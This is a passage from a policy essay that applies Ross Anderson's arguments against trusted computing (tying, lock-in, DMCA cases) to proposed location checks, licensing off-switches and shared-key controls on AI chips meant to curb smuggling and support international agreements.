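Varian also worried about innovation by users. In surveys by Eric von Hippel of MIT, about a quarter of users of computer-aided design software had developed something new for their own use. Researchers were loading inkjet printers with magnetic ink to print circuits, which a locked cartridge might prevent. Asking the manufacturer for permission would not solve this, because innovators can't show that they deserve it before they experiment. If they ask afterwards, they have already spent the money, so the manufacturer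 can demand most of the profit.

Tying can also help a seller charge different customers different prices, which is sometimes efficient. *Economics*, a chapter of Anderson's 2020 textbook, illustrates this with 1,000 apartments in a university town. If many landlords compete, the rent is $1,000 a month. A single landlord who must charge everyone the same earns more by letting only 800 apartments at $1,400, which brings in $1.12 million instead of $1 million but leaves 200 empty. If he can charge each student the most that student will pay, he lets all 1,000, which is efficient. But the richest student now pays $4,000, and the landlord takes all the *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay.

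Anderson accepted that forcing dominant companies to open their formats reduces their reward for creating new products. He thought regulators would find it hard to weigh this against the benefit to future challengers, because established companies can lobby and some of the challengers don't exist yet. He suggested that legislators ask instead whether a TC mechanism increases or decreases consumer surplus.

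This test is stricter than asking whether a practice is efficient. The landlord who charges every student a different rent would fail it, even though he fills every apartment. Cartridge chips might pass if cheaper printers made up for the more expensive ink. The effect on consumers is hard to measure because the higher prices come years after the discount, so the answer depends on how long the regulator waits. Consumers also lose the products that locked-out companies would have made. Nobody can observe that loss, so a regulator applying the test still has to judge the effect on innovation.

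### Legal remedies

Anderson based his remedy on a rule in British patent law. For years, if a patent holder licensed a flour-milling process on condition that the miller buy all his wheat from the patent holder, the patent could not be enforced against that miller. Anderson proposed a similar rule for the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 US law against bypassing copy protection, and its European counterpart. A company that used a trusted-computing lock against competition would lose the legal protection for that lock. Rivals could then try to break it, but he had argued that strong hardware would usually stop them.

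An American court had used the DMCA to protect tying shortly before Anderson wrote. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges with a chip that identified them to the printer, and only Lexmark could refill them. Static Control Components made a chip that imitated Lexmark's so that other companies could refill the cartridges too. In February 2003 a federal judge in Kentucky ordered Static Control to stop selling its chip, and Anderson concluded that US law now appeared to protect such barriers.

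An appeals court lifted the order in October 2004. Lexmark said its chip controlled access to two copyrighted programs, but Judge Sutton (2004) noted in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* that neither was encrypted. The majority held that the chip did not control access to the programs because any buyer could read and copy them. That reasoning would have helped less against TC, which would have encrypted the programs. Another judge, Gilbert Merritt, came closer to Anderson's remedy, writing that companies should not be able to use the DMCA to create monopolies over manufactured goods.

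The dispute continued for another decade. A jury found that Static Control had not induced anyone to infringe Lexmark's patents and advised that Lexmark had misused them, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Static Control Components, Inc v. Lexmark Int’l, Inc*. But the courts dismissed Static Control's federal antitrust claims. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that Static Control could sue Lexmark for false advertising, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*, but Lexmark could still put chips in its cartridges.

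Anderson expected more from European law. The FAQ summarises an analysis by the German law professor Christian Koenig, who found that TC appeared to break EU competition law in several ways. Companies that agree on a standard are exempt from cartel rules only if the standard is non-binding, open and non-discriminatory. According to Anderson's summary, the Trusted Computing Group discriminated against non-members, its fees kept out small companies, and its paid licences put free software at a disadvantage. TC might also help Microsoft extend its monopoly from operating systems to online music. Anderson doubted that the EU would act before 2008, and by then people might depend on TC too much for a ruling to matter. In March 2004 the European Commission ruled against Microsoft over Media Player and the interfaces to its servers, but TC was not part of that case.

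### Where lock-in came from

Office did not lock in its users as Anderson had predicted. Microsoft added optional restrictions on documents, but it also published its newer file formats, which became an international standard in 2008, and free programs can open ordinary Word files. *Economics* gives the price of Office as $500 in the book's previous edition and between $59.99 and £164 in 2019, though these prices may not all be for the same version. Anderson argues that Microsoft had to cut its prices because Google Docs and similar services made it easier to leave Office. This fits the switching-cost rule, but it is the opposite of what he had forecast. He saw a new form of lock-in in the cloud that doesn't require a security chip in the customer's PC, because the provider looks after all the customer's data.

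Apple's iTunes Store also sold songs at first with DRM that tied them to Apple's software and iPods, though it didn't use a TPM. The record companies disliked the power this gave Apple, and by 2009 Apple and Amazon were selling songs without DRM. Anderson was right to doubt that stronger protection would help the record companies much, although he expected the powerful distributor to be Microsoft. Streaming services and film studios still use DRM.

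Anderson thought TC was returning in 2011, when PC makers were preparing to adopt Secure Boot. Unlike the TCPA chip, Secure Boot blocks any operating system without an approved signature from starting. In September he wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper, his research group's blog, that he had heard Microsoft wanted to stop users from turning it off. He said this would shut out Linux and called it "clearly unlawful". The digital-rights group EDRi, in *Free operating systems might be blocked by Windows 8*, cited Article 102 of the EU treaty, since Microsoft could use its dominance in operating systems to become dominant in hardware.

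Microsoft denied the rumour within days, though new Windows 8 PCs would have Secure Boot switched on. A month later, in *Trusted Computing 2.1*, Anderson replied that most users would never switch it off, so companies whose security software loads at start-up would depend on Microsoft. His fear about Linux did not come true for ordinary PCs. Owners can generally turn Secure Boot off, and the main Linux distributions also work with it on, using a small start-up program that Microsoft has signed. He was more accurate about devices with ARM processors, the type used in most tablets. The Software Freedom Law Center reported that Microsoft's certification rules effectively banned most other operating systems from ARM devices sold with Windows 8.

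Phones are much more tightly locked than PCs. An iPhone runs only software with a signature that Apple accepts, and in most countries owners can get apps only from Apple's store. In April 2025 a federal judge in California held Apple in contempt for evading an order to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple gets this power from signature checks and control of the store, without needing remote attestation. The effect on developers is still close to what Anderson feared for companies that depended on Microsoft.

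Android has a clearer case of lock-in through attestation. An app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is running software that Google has certified, and on newer phones the check relies on security hardware. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, complain that some banking apps reject it because Google has not certified it. Schoen feared that banks would treat customers with the wrong browser the same way.

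## Do the same objections apply to AI chips that can be governed remotely?

Attestation lets a bank reject a phone because of the software on it. Researchers and legislators now want related functions in AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centres, which could let a government check which country a chip is in or make it stop working. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that some of these functions might need only a software update, because the chips already have security features such as Secure Boot.

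Anderson did not discuss AI chips in the FAQ or in *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, so applying his arguments to them is extrapolation. How well the arguments fit depends on what the chip lets an outsider do, since someone who can locate a chip has much less power than someone who can stop it.

### Locating, licensing and switching off a chip

Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, and a regulator wants to know whether the chips are still there. GPS is little help because its signals are too weak to get through the building's walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main alternative. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip.

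Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the one-way trip takes about 5, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. This is an upper limit because slow equipment and indirect cables make a chip seem farther away than it is. A limit of 1,000 km rules out mainland China if the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, but not if it is in Hanoi, because Guangzhou and Shenzhen are both within 1,000 km of Hanoi. The regulator would need a faster reply there. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles.

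A location check leaves the chip running wherever it is. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss *offline licensing*, under which a chip works only while it has a valid digital licence. Ansari's (2026) survey of 20 mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a version from the RAND research institute in which a chip's performance drops to 1% of normal when its licence expires. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

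Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build the licence check into thousands of small circuits all over the chip. Each of these "security blocks" performs some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero and it refuses to perform its operation.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises its use.
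3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

The random number changes every time, so an old licence cannot be reused. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

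To switch the chip off, the authoriser stops sending licences instead of sending a shutdown command. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

### Smuggling and agreements between rivals

The immediate reason for these proposals is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that the chips still get there, for example through universities and Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The year before, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had recommended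 software-based location checks so that owners could prove their chips were not in China (CNAS, 2025).

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by another think tank, IAPS, found such software feasible and relatively cheap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most careful assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. Inspectors would still have to visit data centres to follow up the leads.

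Location checks might also benefit honest buyers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the US government could tell where chips had gone, it would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers pass through. In November 2026 the government extended the controls, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian office, who worried about "vilifying an entire region". He was willing to use Nvidia's tracking software if it helped his customers get chips.

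A more ambitious argument concerns agreements between rival countries. If two governments agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, each may suspect the other of cheating and race ahead for fear of falling behind. O'Gara and colleagues think hardware could let each side prove how much computing power it had used without revealing its models. Needham's odometer works the same way, since buyers can believe the mileage because the seller can't cheat.

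Of the proposed designs, *flexHEG* ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), by Petrie and others, addresses central control most directly. It puts a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. The designers recommend open-source components for this processor so that outsiders can inspect how it works. A licence to operate could require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari considers this kind of shared control speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype.

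### Nvidia, China and the Clipper chip

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator mentioned calls by US legislators for location tracking. Nvidia responded in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips contained any of these things and argued that they never should. The post compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

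Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications, but the government kept access to the keys. Nvidia argued that this created a central weakness for attackers to exploit and made users distrust the system. The comparison works better for off-switches than for location checks. An off-switch also depends on keys that somebody has to protect, and customers would have to trust whoever held them. But Petrie's licensing key only allows a chip to run, whereas Clipper's keys gave access to private messages. The landmark servers used for location checks don't need the power to read messages or to control whether a chip runs.

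Nvidia also distinguished hardware switches from optional software that customers control, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. This distinction became less clear on 30 November 2026, when the company announced that *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software reports the identity and location of chips, and its records are used in government audits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that it already covered more than 100,000 chips. The software isn't a kill switch, but these customers must now use it to remain in good standing with Nvidia.

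The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that compulsory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible, though it doesn't show that such checks would stop a determined smuggler.

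The industry's doubts are more convincing for the other functions. Ansari rates software-based location checks as "near-term" but says off-switches still require research and development. By one estimate in the survey, chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and it would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari objects to remote disablement mainly on political grounds, because whoever could disable the chips would have "a single point of geopolitical leverage", which many countries would refuse to accept.

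### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, deals with location. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether they have been illegally diverted. The department could choose signal-delay checks or periodic inspections, so the act would not necessarily make every chip report its location.

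On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but as of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text.

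Supporters deny that the act would lead to kill switches. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that it "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be interpreted as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce therefore could not use the act to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

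### Who would hold the keys?

Anderson feared the power of whoever controlled the trusted computing infrastructure. Microsoft could reply that Palladium had no master key, but Petrie's off-switch needs a key, or a set of keys, on which every chip depends. If somebody destroyed all the copies, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. He leaves open who these parties should be.

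Sharing a key doesn't remove the power to shut chips down. Suppose five governments share a key, and three must sign each licence. No government can shut down the chips alone, but any three can by refusing to sign. If all five must sign, any one of them can. In general, if *k* of *n* governments must sign, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the chips. A low *k* makes a shutdown harder, but it also makes it easier for a few governments to license chips that the others oppose. Failing to respond has the same effect as refusing, and Ansari lists this among the unsolved problems.

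Petrie's design gives foreign buyers a better reason to worry than Anderson's "two red buttons", for which he described no mechanism. The authoriser would only have to stop issuing licences, and the chips would stop working when their current ones ran out, perhaps after a few days. The H20 dispute suggests that suspicion of a kill switch can cause trouble for a vendor even when it denies having one. A location check can't shut down a chip, but a government could use the results to block a customer's next purchase.

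Anderson also expected censorship to spread "a step at a time" from the uses that justified it. Some advocates of hardware mechanisms see being able to add uses later as an advantage. O'Gara and colleagues want to give governments a set of tools to choose from, because researchers can't anticipate every future use or know whether it will be desirable. They mention that location checks could later be combined with "geolocking", which disables chips in prohibited places. This might not require new chips, since Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch that used existing security hardware and new firmware. A legal promise that a chip will only report its location is therefore weaker if the maker can use an update to change what the chip does.

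The expansion would affect fewer people directly than Anderson feared. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Their owners are mostly companies and governments, which can negotiate or sue more easily than the owner of a home PC. But millions of people use AI services that run on these chips and would notice if the chips stopped.

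### Would it strengthen Nvidia?

Anderson's argument about dominant vendors also applies well to these chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers buy Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips in bulk to train AI models, against its terms of service. They suggest that Nvidia could benefit from monitoring its chips by using it to "segment the market". A function that the government wanted for security would then help Nvidia charge its AI customers more, which would probably fail Anderson's consumer-surplus test.

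Much of Nvidia's power doesn't depend on such functions. Because its chips are scarce, it can already set conditions for buying them. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are before it allocates any chips, and that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Compulsory tracking would give Nvidia more information about companies that compete with its other customers. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

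The objection about document lock-in applies poorly to AI chips, because a chip licence doesn't encrypt a customer's models or data, so the customer can still copy them to another company's chips. Nvidia's customers do have high switching costs, but mainly because so much AI software is written for its chips.

The ink-cartridge problem could still arise in another form. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between components to verify how many chips a customer has connected for a training run. If Nvidia decided which components received the keys, it could exclude a rival's networking equipment and cite security. The risk would depend on who controlled the keys and whether rivals had a right to obtain them.

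### Songs, chips and AI models

Anderson's censorship argument began with "break once, run everywhere", which is true of songs but not of chips, because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. A smuggler who gets one locked chip to work has only that one working chip, and training a leading AI model can take more than 100,000.

A lock on AI chips can therefore succeed without being perfect. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If unlocking each chip took a skilled team one week, unlocking 10,000 would take that team about 192 years. The comparison with songs becomes closer if unlocking one chip makes the next easier to unlock. For instance, a stolen licensing key could unlock every chip that accepts it, which is why Petrie wants to divide keys among several parties and batches.

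This difference also removes the original reason for a blacklist of files. A regulator who wants to stop chip smuggling has no leaked file to track down, and a chip can be located or switched off without anyone knowing what it is computing. Anderson's examples of a court filing or a dissident's leaflet have no close equivalent here.

A trained AI model, however, is a file, and anyone who has trained or stolen a dangerous one can copy it as easily as a song. To stop people from running that model, a government would need to control more than the chips that trained it. Other chips would have to detect the model and block it, which is much closer to Anderson's blacklist. Location checks and Petrie's off-switch can't do this. FlexHEG might, since its second processor would monitor the data that enters the chip and could apply rules about how people use a model.

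### When the owner is the adversary

Safford defended IBM's security chip by arguing that it protects the owner from outsiders. Nobody can make that argument for location checks or government off-switches. Petrie's main adversary is a secret project that has $1 billion and possesses the chips, and his more ambitious aim is to resist a national government.

Honest owners might want an off-switch in case of theft, but for that they could hold the licensing key themselves. A key that only the government holds also guards against the owner, as does a location check that the owner cannot falsify, even if most owners have nothing to hide and welcome a way to prove it.

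Owner override, which Schoen proposed for PCs, would let owners choose what their AI chips reported. That would defeat the purpose of remote governance, because a smuggler in Shenzhen could report that a chip was in Malaysia. Honest owners would need other protections, such as a published design they could check, limits on what the governance function could reveal or disable, and a right to appeal if an authoriser refused a licence. FlexHEG's open-source components would help owners check the design, but would not give them any say over how the governments holding the keys used those keys.
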